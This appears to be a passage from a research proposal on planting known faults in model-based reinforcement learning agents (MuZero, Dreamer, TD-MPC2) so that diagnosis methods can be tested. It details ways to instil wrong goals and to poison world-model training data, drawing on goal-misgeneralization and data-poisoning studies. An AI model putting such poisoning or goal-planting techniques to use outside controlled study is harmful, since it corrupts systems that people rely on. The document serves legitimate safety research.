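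The compute needed for training varies widely, even for one algorithm. He and colleagues needed about 3 hours on 8 processor cores to train a MuZero agent to balance a pole, 20 hours for one that lands a spacecraft, and 40 hours on 2 graphics processors and 48 cores for one that plays Breakout. Thirty pole-balancing agents would take about 90 hours on one such machine. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) used TD-MPC instead, citing the heavy compute that MuZero's Atari experiments require and the lack of a known reliable open-source replication. Public implementations do exist, and He and colleagues used one for the small tasks, after tuning several settings, and another for Breakout. A third-generation Dreamer agent needs only one graphics processor, but Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*,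 used 58 GPU-days on a 350-million-parameter world model in the style of Dreamer 4. Thirty seeds of that model would take almost five GPU-years.

A model error also causes harm at different times in different agents. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it affects a planner's choice of the next action, whereas it affects an agent like Dreamer through training.

Given these differences, a reasonable but untested plan would be to build the first matched pair in Dreamer, because its predictions are the easiest to inspect and it's the natural choice for studying inherited value errors. The second pair could use a small MuZero with a decoder, to check that a diagnosis also works when the agent plans as it acts. TD-MPC2 makes more sense if the harm involves continuous movement, such as hitting a shelf too hard.

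### Why the unaltered agent comes first

Suppose the experimenter plants agent B's fault in a Dreamer agent, so that its world model estimates the probability of breakage as 0. The robot crosses the wet patch whenever this estimate is below 0.2. If unaltered agents trained with other seeds give estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, the planted 0 stands out. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 0.6, some already break parcels because of a model error that nobody planted. Agent A, whose planted fault is in its reward, could have the same ordinary error. A diagnosis that blamed its world model would then be partly right, so the experimenter could not score it as a mistake.

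The number of unaltered agents limits how confident the experimenter can be that an error is rare. If none of 30 agents shows the error, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With ten agents the upper limit is about 26%, and with three it is 63%.

### How wrong an ordinary MuZero model is

He and colleagues made the most direct measurements of this background in MuZero. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task) for 100,000 steps, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on Breakout for 500,000 steps, although their table of Breakout settings lists only ten seeds. They saved each agent's weights at intervals so that they could test it at different stages of training.

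They started from a state that the agent had reached, took a sequence of *h* actions in the real environment, and ran the same sequence through the learned model. If *r* is a real reward and *u* a predicted one, the value prediction error is

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}u_t^{k}\right|.$$

For a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences it would produce, then took the absolute value. Overestimates and underestimates can therefore cancel. For example, if the model is 2 too high on one sequence and 2 too low on an equally likely one, the policy's error is 0.

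This measure tests the representation function, the dynamics function and the reward head together, but not the value head. It can't distinguish agent A from agent B, because both predict 10 for a trip that breaks the parcel, when the true total is 0. The measure is useful for recording how wrong an agent normally is, but an experimenter needs other measures to locate the error.

He and colleagues first tested each model on the agent's own policy, the easiest case because that policy had collected the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The agents had unrolled their models for the same number of steps in training, so predicting beyond the trained horizon did not cause the growth.

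They then tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable, which made the data less varied.

No sensible agent would try many of those sequences, so the researchers also ran a cross-checkpoint test, which uses the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so an early agent searching with its model may fail to recognise a good policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because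 five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to diverge. When the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three environments, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between stages became clearer.

### How the policy prior hides model error

Agents with such models still play well. He and colleagues found that MuZero's search did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training, but some of the gain may come from the value head, which the search also uses. To isolate the model's effect, they replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model, up to 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They then compared search using the learned model with search using the true model, each guided by either the policy prior or a uniform prior.

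With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, search in the learned model beat the policy network by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never beat it in Breakout, regardless of the number of simulations.

The prior matters so much because the search formula multiplies it into the bonus for trying an action. After 50 simulations, the bonus for an untried action is about 8.9 times its prior probability, so an action with a prior of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.09. If the search scores untried actions as 0 and another action has a mean return of 0.7, the search does not try the low-prior action, and the model's prediction about it cannot affect the choice. With a uniform prior over four actions, the bonus is 2.2, so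 the search tries the action and a wrong prediction can lead to a bad choice.

MuZero's policy prior is trained to match the choices of earlier searches, so it favours the actions that are most common in the training data, and the model is most accurate for those actions. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Searches guided by the policy prior stayed closer to it and encountered smaller value prediction errors than searches with a uniform prior.

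A planted model error can therefore be present without ever affecting what the agent does. If the prior gives the short route a probability of 0.01, a robot whose model wrongly predicts a dry floor may still take the long route. Running the search with a uniform prior would make the planted error affect the agent's behavior, but ordinary errors would affect it too, so the unaltered agents also need to be run with a uniform prior.

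### What decoded latent states add

A total of predicted rewards doesn't show which events the model predicted. Guei and colleagues examined these predictions more directly by training MuZero with a decoder on five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The average score in Breakout was 359 with the decoder and 383 without it, while in Ms. Pacman it was 4,529 with the decoder and 3,733 without it. Performance improved slightly in the board games and barely changed in Pong. They analysed one main model per game, so these differences may be due to chance as much as to the decoder. The trained models are available to download, so an experimenter with little computing power could start with them.

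The decoded boards were accurate after a few imagined moves and blurry after 20. Atari predictions deteriorated sooner, especially for small moving objects. When Guei and colleagues unrolled the Atari models beyond the five steps used in training, the decoded images became very different from the real ones, while the decoded boards stayed roughly accurate. Positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered, were decoded less accurately than recent ones. These results agree with the pattern He and colleagues had found in rewards.

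Some errors did not come from the dynamics function. In Breakout, the ball was missing even when the decoder reconstructed a real observation, before any imagined step. Either the latent state left the ball out or the decoder could not recover it. An experimenter who saw only the predicted images might conclude that the model had predicted the ball's disappearance. In Pong, the reward error spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong time, which could be mistaken for a faulty reward head. Adding a decoder also changes the agent, because the decoder's loss helps train the latent state. Results from an agent trained with a decoder may therefore not hold for a MuZero agent trained without it.

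Guei and colleagues also asked why the agents play well despite these errors. A tree search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average over a sequence of imagined states was much closer to the target than single estimates were. They argue theoretically that search still finds the best action eventually if the errors average to zero. In Pong the errors did not cancel, but they stayed within a narrow range. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, probably because the errors built up.

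Averaging more predictions can cancel out noise, but it shouldn't remove the error caused by a planted fault. If a model always predicts a dry floor, for example, every imagined crossing is wrong in the same direction. Experimenters should therefore record whether each prediction was too high or too low, which the absolute errors in the MuZero studies don't show.

### Do newer agents make the same errors?

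He and colleagues first reported their results in 2023 and warned that the results might not carry over to agents trained with other losses. Later work offers partial parallels. *Tape* (2026) is a benchmark in which the hidden rules of a simple grid world change between training and testing. It includes an agent modelled on the third-generation Dreamer. The agent's prediction error was about four times larger by 16 imagined steps, and it solved 3.6% of tasks under changed rules, compared with 18.7% for a planner that had the true dynamics. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) found that errors accumulated with the horizon in a Dreamer-style model for flying a quadrotor.

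*Beckmann World Models* (2026) tests policy evaluation as He and colleagues did, but with a model that predicts video. It compares predicted and simulated scores for seven policies on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, using 300 paired trials per policy. Its model's mean error was 0.010, compared with 0.020 and 0.031 for two versions of a rival model. The paper notes that correlation alone is not enough to judge a simulator, because a model can rank policies well and still get their scores wrong.

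For TD-MPC2, the more serious background error may be in the value head. Chang and colleagues compared it with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but normally does not plan with it. The two models were about equally accurate, but on 12 tasks from a standard robot-control suite, planning improved TD-MPC2's score in 11 and lowered MR.Q's in all 12. Planning made MR.Q collect data with actions its policy network would not have chosen, and its value head then overestimated returns in nearly every environment. The results are averaged over ten seeds, so they are fairly solid evidence that a more accurate model does not by itself produce better choices.

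Whether a value estimate is too high or too low depends on which policy's return it is compared with. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that on hard tasks TD-MPC2's policy network performs much worse than its planner, so the value head learns the policy network's lower returns. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) argues that this mismatch lets errors build up over training. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value head on a stronger agent's actions and found that the values were too low. When TD-MPC2 had been trained without planning, they were much too low and nearly the same for every episode. These errors resemble the ones early MuZero models made about later policies, except that here the fault is in the value head.

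Chang and colleagues also show that a search can fail even when the model and the values are correct. In their example, one action out of ten moves the agent along a chain towards a reward, and any other action makes the reward unreachable. If the search samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions, it finds a good one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10³)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With sequences of ten actions, the probability is about one in ten million.

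### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Errors on rare actions suggest that gaps in the training data cause them. Hansen and Wang tested this explanation on their Dreamer 4-style model, using a dataset of 210 simulated control tasks. The model's errors were concentrated in states that the data rarely covered. When they trained the model further, sampling tasks equally often instead of in proportion to their length, its predictions improved slightly on average. They conclude that poor data coverage is the main cause of such errors. The experiment supports coverage as one cause, but the small gain doesn't show that it is the only important one.

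A test may seem well covered by the agent's experience and still contain combinations the agent has rarely encountered. For example, the robot may have carried parcels over dry floors and crossed wet floors empty-handed, but rarely carried a parcel over a wet floor. An experimenter would look for a planted fault in this kind of combination.

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases. They trained models on expert recordings of four tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals but the same physics. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block it learned to push in Push-T. Statistical checks confirmed that the positions and actions in the variants were individually familiar but that many combinations of them were rare. Avoid-T would also suit a study of planted faults, because a simulator can count touches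 regardless of the reward.

Planning with LeWorldModel, which predicts in a learned latent space, succeeded in 84.7% of Push-T episodes but only 27.3% of Avoid-T episodes. With DriftWorld, which predicts images, success fell from 43.3% on Push-T to 0% on Avoid-T. With a third model, trained to keep track of changes that the agent can control, success stayed at about 85% on both tasks.

To rule out perception errors, Nam and colleagues also trained predictors on the simulator's true positions and angles. These succeeded in more than 99% of Avoid-T episodes but did worse when the new goal required contact. One predictor's success rate fell from 92.7% on Push-T to 70.7% on a variant with a different target position for the block, and its one-step error grew by a factor of 476, though from only about 0.000005. In another task, the same type of predictor had 14 times its usual error on a variant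 without contact, yet its success rate rose from 30% to 95%. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail.

Expert recordings can also teach a model to ignore actions. If the expert always moves towards the block, a model can ignore the action it receives and still predict the next position with zero training error. Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the experts' behaviour was most uniform. Their models, none of which was MuZero, Dreamer or TD-MPC, learned only from recordings, so an agent that explores for itself may ignore actions in fewer situations. Hansen and Wang instead shuffle actions between examples and treat the model as ignoring them if its error rises by less than 10%.

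### A baseline protocol

The following protocol is a proposal based on these studies. The experimenter first trains unaltered agents, preferably 30, and takes the measurements below in each before planting any fault. Every agent, altered or not, should start from the same saved states, because He and colleagues caution that errors are not directly comparable when the states differ.

| Measure | Compare with | Likely source of a difference |
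|---|---|---|
| Decoded encoding of a real observation | The simulator's state | Encoder or decoder |
| Decoded prediction after *h* imagined steps | Decoded encoding of the real observation *h* steps later | Dynamics |
| Predicted reward one step from a real observation | The true reward | Reward head, or information missing from the latent state |
| Predicted reward after *h* imagined steps | The true reward at that step | Dynamics and reward head together |
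| Value head's estimate | The discounted return that the same policy earns | Value head, including inherited value error |
| Route chosen by the agent's search in the simulator, with true rewards and no value head | The best route | Too little search, or a misleading policy prior |

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) shows how to take some of these measurements in a trained Dreamer agent. The method decodes 16 predicted steps, compares them with the real steps once they occur, and averages the observation and reward errors separately. But the actor chooses the imagined actions, which may differ from those the agent later takes. For a baseline, the experimenter should feed the model the recorded actions, so that a difference in actions isn't counted as a prediction error.

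Each agent needs testing on its own policy, on policies from earlier and later checkpoints, and on both the safe and the harmful route, even if it never chooses the harmful one. Testing on unlikely action sequences and unfamiliar combinations, such as a parcel on a wet floor, shows how much the model's errors grow outside its training data. MuZero should also search with a uniform prior. Another test swaps actions, but only in states where the simulator confirms that the action makes a difference.

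Useful horizons are one step, the length that the agent uses in training or planning (5 or 10 steps for the MuZero agents above, 16 for Dreamer, 3 for TD-MPC2), and the length of a whole trip. At each horizon, the experimenter records the average signed error, its spread across seeds, and how often the model predicts the harm compared with how often the simulator produces it. A planted fault has to be large enough to stand out from this spread. If the unaltered agents put the probability of breakage between 0.3 and 0.6, a planted estimate of 0.25 is too close to that range and wouldn't change the robot's route, while an estimate of 0.05 would be well outside the range and would change the route.

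## Training an agent to hold a wrong objective

After measuring the baseline, the experimenter can try to give agent A its fault, which is to predict breakages correctly but score them as harmless. There are at least three ways to do this. The experimenter can train the agent only in situations where the intended goal and a wrong one call for the same behaviour, alter the rewards the agent learns from, or retrain only the parts of an already trained agent that score outcomes and choose actions. Several groups have tried the first method, though the experiments described below all used agents without a learned world model. The other two are proposed designs based on how MuZero and Dreamer train.

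### The coin and the wall

The starting point is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. An agent could therefore collect every reward either by looking for the coin or by just running right. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach.

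The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal, an example of goal misgeneralization. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin, and larger shares helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they worked out how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the visible coin less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

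Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests it found displaced coins only by accident. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level.

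In the original study, the agents' actor learned to go right, while their critic learned to value being at the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value was highest just before the wall. Repeating this training with MuZero might therefore produce different behaviour, because MuZero's search uses the value head directly when it chooses a move.

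### When rare exceptions fail to correct a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when exceptions are too rare to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal, or proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than a set amount of the true return.

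Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so it loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds a perfect policy. If it can end with any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may end with this one. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and following the proxy lowers the return by 0.8 on each, the agent's average return in training is 0.008 below the best. If every level after training is distinguishing, it is 0.8 below. The theorem shows that such a policy is within ε of the best in training, but not that training will find it.

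The test used a mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese usually lay in one corner, and in the second, it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. With levels drawn at random from a fixed mix, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to correct them. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

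They also tried training methods based on regret, the gap between an agent's return on a level and the best return possible there. A method that selects high-regret levels will keep finding the exceptions as long as the agent ignores the true goal. In theory, this works however rare the exceptions are. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return after training is within ε of the best, at least when the agent can observe the whole level. In the corner maze, every regret-based method corrected the agent when exceptions made up 1% of levels, a share at which random sampling had failed.

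The practical methods still had thresholds of their own, partly because some could only replay exceptions they had already encountered. The most advanced method, which edited levels and used the exact best return, worked at every non-zero share tested. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the highest one so far, it did worse than random sampling in the key maze. Agents rarely scored highly by chance where chests were scarce, so their regret was hard to estimate.

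An experimenter who wants the wrong goal to survive should instead draw levels at random from a fixed mix with few or no exceptions. A replay buffer that samples surprising episodes more often could have an effect like regret-based selection, so it is safer to turn that off. The thresholds may also be lower for MuZero and Dreamer, because their reward heads learn directly from recorded rewards. A few displaced coins might correct a reward prediction long before they would correct a policy, so it makes sense to start with no exceptions and increase the share in small steps.

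### Goals that outlast their training

A wrong goal may also survive from earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then continued training copies of each agent on 8 second goals, which gave 108 agents for their main behavioural analysis. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The agents had no learned world model, and each had only one seed.

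Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that none of these agents had trained on. Each of the 276 possible pairs was a test environment, and they ran each agent 100 times in each one. Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

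To check, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If objects A and B have scores *V*(A) and *V*(B), the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V(A)-V(B))/400}}.$$

If A leads B by 200 points, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. If B also leads C by 200 points, A leads C by 400, and the agent should choose A over C about 91% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the agents' choices were largely consistent with one another.

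That percentage is an average over nearly 300 agents, some of which trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares of the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points.

The scores also show whether an agent pursues an object at all. Brown and Young treated running out of time as a third option and set its score to zero, so a negative score means the agent runs out of time more often than it reaches the object. Scores that predict new choices and are well above zero for some objects are good evidence of a coherent goal. However, the scores can't show which part of the agent is responsible. An actor that always steers towards anything red would produce consistent scores even if its critic valued something else.

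After the second stage of training, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If both goals were red, the second stage made the agent value red more, but it valued the new shape much less than an agent trained only on the second goal did. Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An experimenter could therefore plant a wrong goal by training an agent on a conspicuous proxy first and the intended goal second.

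Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage and 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version without the order of the stages scored 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation, although it mattered more when the two goals shared a feature.

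### Coinciding goals in MuZero and Dreamer

The three procedures affect different parts of the two agents.

| Procedure | What the experimenter changes | What trains differently in MuZero | What trains differently in Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinciding goals | The training situations | The whole network | The world model, reward head, critic and actor |
| Altered labels | The recorded rewards | The whole network, through its combined loss | The reward head, critic and actor, and the world model through the reward loss |
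| Frozen dynamics | The recorded rewards, after normal training | The reward head, value head and policy prior | The reward head, critic and actor |

When the intended goal and a proxy coincide in training, an agent can in principle pursue the proxy and still have a correct world model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that such an agent exists. In the training situations, the two goals have exactly the same best policies, so an agent that does well by one also does well by the other. The proof does not show that MuZero or Dreamer would learn to be such an agent.

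The gap in the training data also affects the world model. A robot that has never carried a parcel over a wet floor has had no chance to learn that parcels break there, so it may break them because its world model is wrong. With Dreamer, the experimenter could add recorded trips over wet floors and use them to train reconstruction and dynamics, but not the reward head or the critic. Imagined trips could still start from those states, because the reward head would score them without using the true reward.

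MuZero could not learn from such trips because the recordings lack the targets it trains on. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes MuZero's world model as learning simply to predict future rewards, values and actions. The experimenter would have to add another loss, such as the one that trains a decoder.

The way episodes end can cause another leak. In CoinRun, the episode ends at the coin, which in training is also at the wall. Dreamer's continuation output may learn that the wall ends episodes, which is a model error. If it correctly learns that the coin ends them, an agent that values the wall has an incentive to avoid the coin, which is not the behaviour the experimenter wanted to plant. Fixed-length episodes avoid both problems.

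This procedure also gives the experimenter little control over how strongly the agent holds the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so it made sense to collect shields. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even when this meant getting fewer apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and a constant preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

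### Altering the reward labels

Altering labels gives more control over the goal. The robot trains in the ordinary warehouse, including its wet floors, but the experimenter changes the recorded penalty for a broken parcel from 10 to 0. The world model can then learn from real breakages while the reward head learns to assign them no penalty.

The resulting agent has an objective error caused by a misspecified reward, not by goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the agent scores on the reward used in training. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well on it, while one that has misgeneralized its goal scores badly on it in new situations. The relabelled robot will therefore break parcels during training as well as afterwards.

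The experimenter has to change most of the breakage labels. If a share *f* of breakages is falsely labelled, the reward head should learn an average penalty of 10(1 − *f*). The short route is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 10(1 − *f*), or 5 + 5*f*, which exceeds the long route's 8 only when *f* is above 0.6. Partial relabelling could also make the planted fault unrealistically easy to find in Dreamer. As Hafner and colleagues explain, Dreamer's reward head spreads probability over a range of possible rewards and outputs their weighted average, so a mixture of true and false labels could appear as two separate peaks.

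In Dreamer, the critic's training on stored trips must also use the false labels, or the true penalties will keep correcting the critic. The reward loss helps train the latent state, so the false labels can also partly change the world model, although reconstruction still encourages the latent state to record broken parcels.

The leak is likely to be worse in MuZero, whose latent state may stop recording breakages once they no longer affect the reward. A small penalty for breakage would be better than none. In the deterministic warehouse, where every fast crossing breaks the parcel, a penalty of 1 makes the short route worth 9, so the robot still prefers it to the long route, which is worth 8. Breakage also still affects the reward that the model has to predict.

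Altered rewards also change the data that the agent collects. A robot that always takes the short route sees more of the wet floors and less of the corridor, so its world model may predict wet floors better and the corridor worse. The experimenter can prevent this by training altered and unaltered agents on the same recorded experience. However, *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* found that critics tend to overestimate returns when agents learn from fixed data. The unaltered agents should therefore also learn only from the recorded data, so that both groups have this error.

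### Retraining the heads with the dynamics frozen

The third procedure starts with a fully trained, unaltered agent. With Dreamer, the experimenter freezes the encoder, recurrent network, dynamics predictor, decoder and continuation output, then trains a new reward head on altered labels. The experimenter then trains a new critic and actor inside the frozen model. Retraining only the reward head and critic would not change the robot's behaviour, because Dreamer's actor chooses actions without using either of them. Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialised reward heads and critics can start with large predictions that delay learning, so they initialised the output weights to zero. Doing the same would make sense here.

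With MuZero, the experimenter freezes the representation function and the part of the dynamics function that predicts the next latent state. The search uses the retrained reward and value heads immediately, but the old policy prior still gives the long route a higher probability and may keep the search from trying the short one. The experimenter therefore also needs to retrain the prior on the visit counts from the new searches. If the value head and the prior share layers, the experimenter should separate them first.

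This procedure gives the strongest guarantee against leaks, because the experimenter can compare the two agents' files to confirm that no frozen weight has changed. The same weights can still produce different errors in use, because the altered robot visits places that the original one avoided. He and colleagues found that MuZero's models were less accurate for policies other than the one that had collected the data. A frozen model can't learn from the new experience, so its original training needs to include plenty of wet crossings.

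The starting world model should also be as accurate as possible, because accuracy should make the planted objective easier to see. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a biased reward model. Improving the transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

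One drawback is that the new heads can only use information that the latent state already contains. Removing a penalty for breakage should work, because the original agent needed to predict breakages, but rewarding the robot for stopping beside a blue shelf might fail in MuZero if colour had never affected its rewards. The fault is also artificial because it sits in parts that the experimenter has just replaced, which may make it easier to locate than a fault that developed along with the rest of the agent.

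Freezing the dynamics seems the best choice for a first experiment, because the experimenter needs to be sure where the fault is. If a diagnosis succeeds there, relabelling provides a harder test, and coinciding goals provide a test closer to how a fault might arise by accident.

### Acceptance checks

Shah and colleagues required the agent in each of their examples of goal misgeneralization to behave well in training but badly in the test, to visibly keep its capabilities, and to perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the test. The first requirement doesn't suit agents with altered rewards, which may misbehave from the start. An agent intended for a matched pair also needs a check on its world model. The checks proposed below adapt these requirements.

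**Competence.** On dry floors, the altered robot's delivery times and collisions should fall within the range of the unaltered agents. On wet floors, it should still reach the shelf efficiently. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that missed the coin, and getting stuck should likewise count as a failure of competence here. Shah and colleagues also suggest testing for a capability by checking whether a little extra training brings it out faster than training from scratch. A copy of the altered robot should therefore learn the safe route quickly once it receives the correct rewards.

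To test whether the robot has a consistent wrong goal, the experimenter can offer it pairs of routes that differ in length, delivery reward and risk of breakage, then fit Elo scores to some of its choices and use them to predict the others. If the robot has no penalty for breakage, routes that differ only in that risk should have nearly equal scores, whereas an unaltered agent should prefer the safer one. The robot should also abandon the short route when that route leads to a shelf the robot has learned is worth only 7, since the long route is still worth 8. A robot that keeps taking the short route may only be following a habit in its actor or policy prior.

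In a small grid world, the experimenter can also test whether a robot's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule without one. Langosco and colleagues did this for simulated paths. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the robot had a goal when its path headed competently to the wrong place, and a 0.07 probability when it mostly wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

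The altered agents should predict positions, breakages and episode endings about as accurately as the unaltered agents when both start from the same saved states and use the same actions. Predicted rewards need a separate comparison with the altered labels, because a reward head that has learned those labels perfectly will appear inaccurate when compared with the true rewards. With MuZero, comparing states depends on a decoder.

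The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, because a statistical test on only a few agents can easily miss a difference that matters. If the unaltered agents estimate the probability of breakage at between 0.4 and 0.6, an altered agent that estimates it at 0.15 should fail the check. Even with the true penalty of 10, that agent would value the short route at 8.5 and take it, so it has a model error as well as the planted objective error. The experimenter should also report how many agents failed each check, since a procedure that produces one acceptable agent in twenty may have left smaller unintended changes in the one that passed.

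## Training a matching agent with a wrong world model

Agent B needs a reward head that gives a broken parcel its full penalty of 10, and a world model that predicts too few breakages on wet floors. An experimenter can withhold the recordings that show parcels breaking there, change the outcomes in those recordings, or retrain only the dynamics model of a finished agent. Researchers have used related methods for other purposes, such as testing security and adapting robots to new conditions. The designs below modify those methods and are proposals unless a study is named.

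### Withholding transitions

The simplest method is to delete from the training data every trip on which the robot carried a parcel over a wet floor. Too little data produces model errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trained models of simple mazes on 500 recorded transitions each, and the models predicted only 84% to 88% of transitions correctly, depending on maze size.

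Deletion leaves a gap in which the model may predict an intact parcel, a broken one or a blur, and the experimenter can't choose which. Deletion can also damage the objective. If parcels only broke on wet floors, the reward head gets no examples of breakage and can't learn the penalty, so the data needs breakages from another cause, such as parcels that fall off a shelf. The encoder may also fail to recognise a parcel on a wet floor, which would be a perception error. With Dreamer, the experimenter could instead keep the recordings and omit the dynamics loss at the steps where parcels break. The encoder and reward head would still learn from those steps, but their training also shapes the recurrent network, which might learn part of what the experimenter wanted to hide.

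Another way to withhold transitions is to change the rules after training. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, used a grid world in which a yellow key opens a door during training and only a blue key opens it afterwards. This changes the dynamics but not the reward. In another test, lava that used to end the episode with a reward of −1 becomes safe, which changes both. The experimenter could train the robot in a warehouse where crossing the wet floor is harmless, then test it on the ordinary floor.

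Learning has to stop before the test begins. Agent B expects safety, so if it kept learning, real breakages would soon start to correct its model. Balloch's Dreamer agent adapted fully when safe lava became harmful, but it never found the shortcut across the lava when harmful lava became safe. These results average only three runs, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that expects harm stays away and collects no evidence, while one that expects safety walks in and discovers the harm.

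### Relabelling outcomes

Relabelling lets the experimenter choose which wrong prediction the world model learns. If the parcel broke during a trip, the experimenter restores the state saved just before the breakage, switches breakage off in the simulator and runs the trip to its end. The new recording replaces the old one. Editing only the parcel's appearance would leave the penalty of 10 in the recording, so the reward head would learn to penalise intact parcels.

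If the experimenter replaces a share *f* of the breakages, the model should learn a breakage probability of 0.5(1 − *f*). The short route is then worth 5 + 5*f*, the same as for agent A when a share *f* of its breakages has a false label. If the training result matches this calculation, *f* again has to exceed 0.6.

Security research confirms that altered recordings can change an agent's behaviour. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), changing a small share of the fine-tuning data altered TD-MPC2's learned dynamics and caused large drops in performance. Dreamer may be harder to alter. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports that R2-Dreamer, a variant that does not reconstruct images, tended to predict a different but still valid state. To pass the fault on to new policies, the researchers had to alter 25% of the data and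 also target the critic, so the error was no longer only in the world model. Agent B's error may be easier to teach, because an intact parcel beyond the wet patch is a valid and familiar state.

### Retraining only the dynamics

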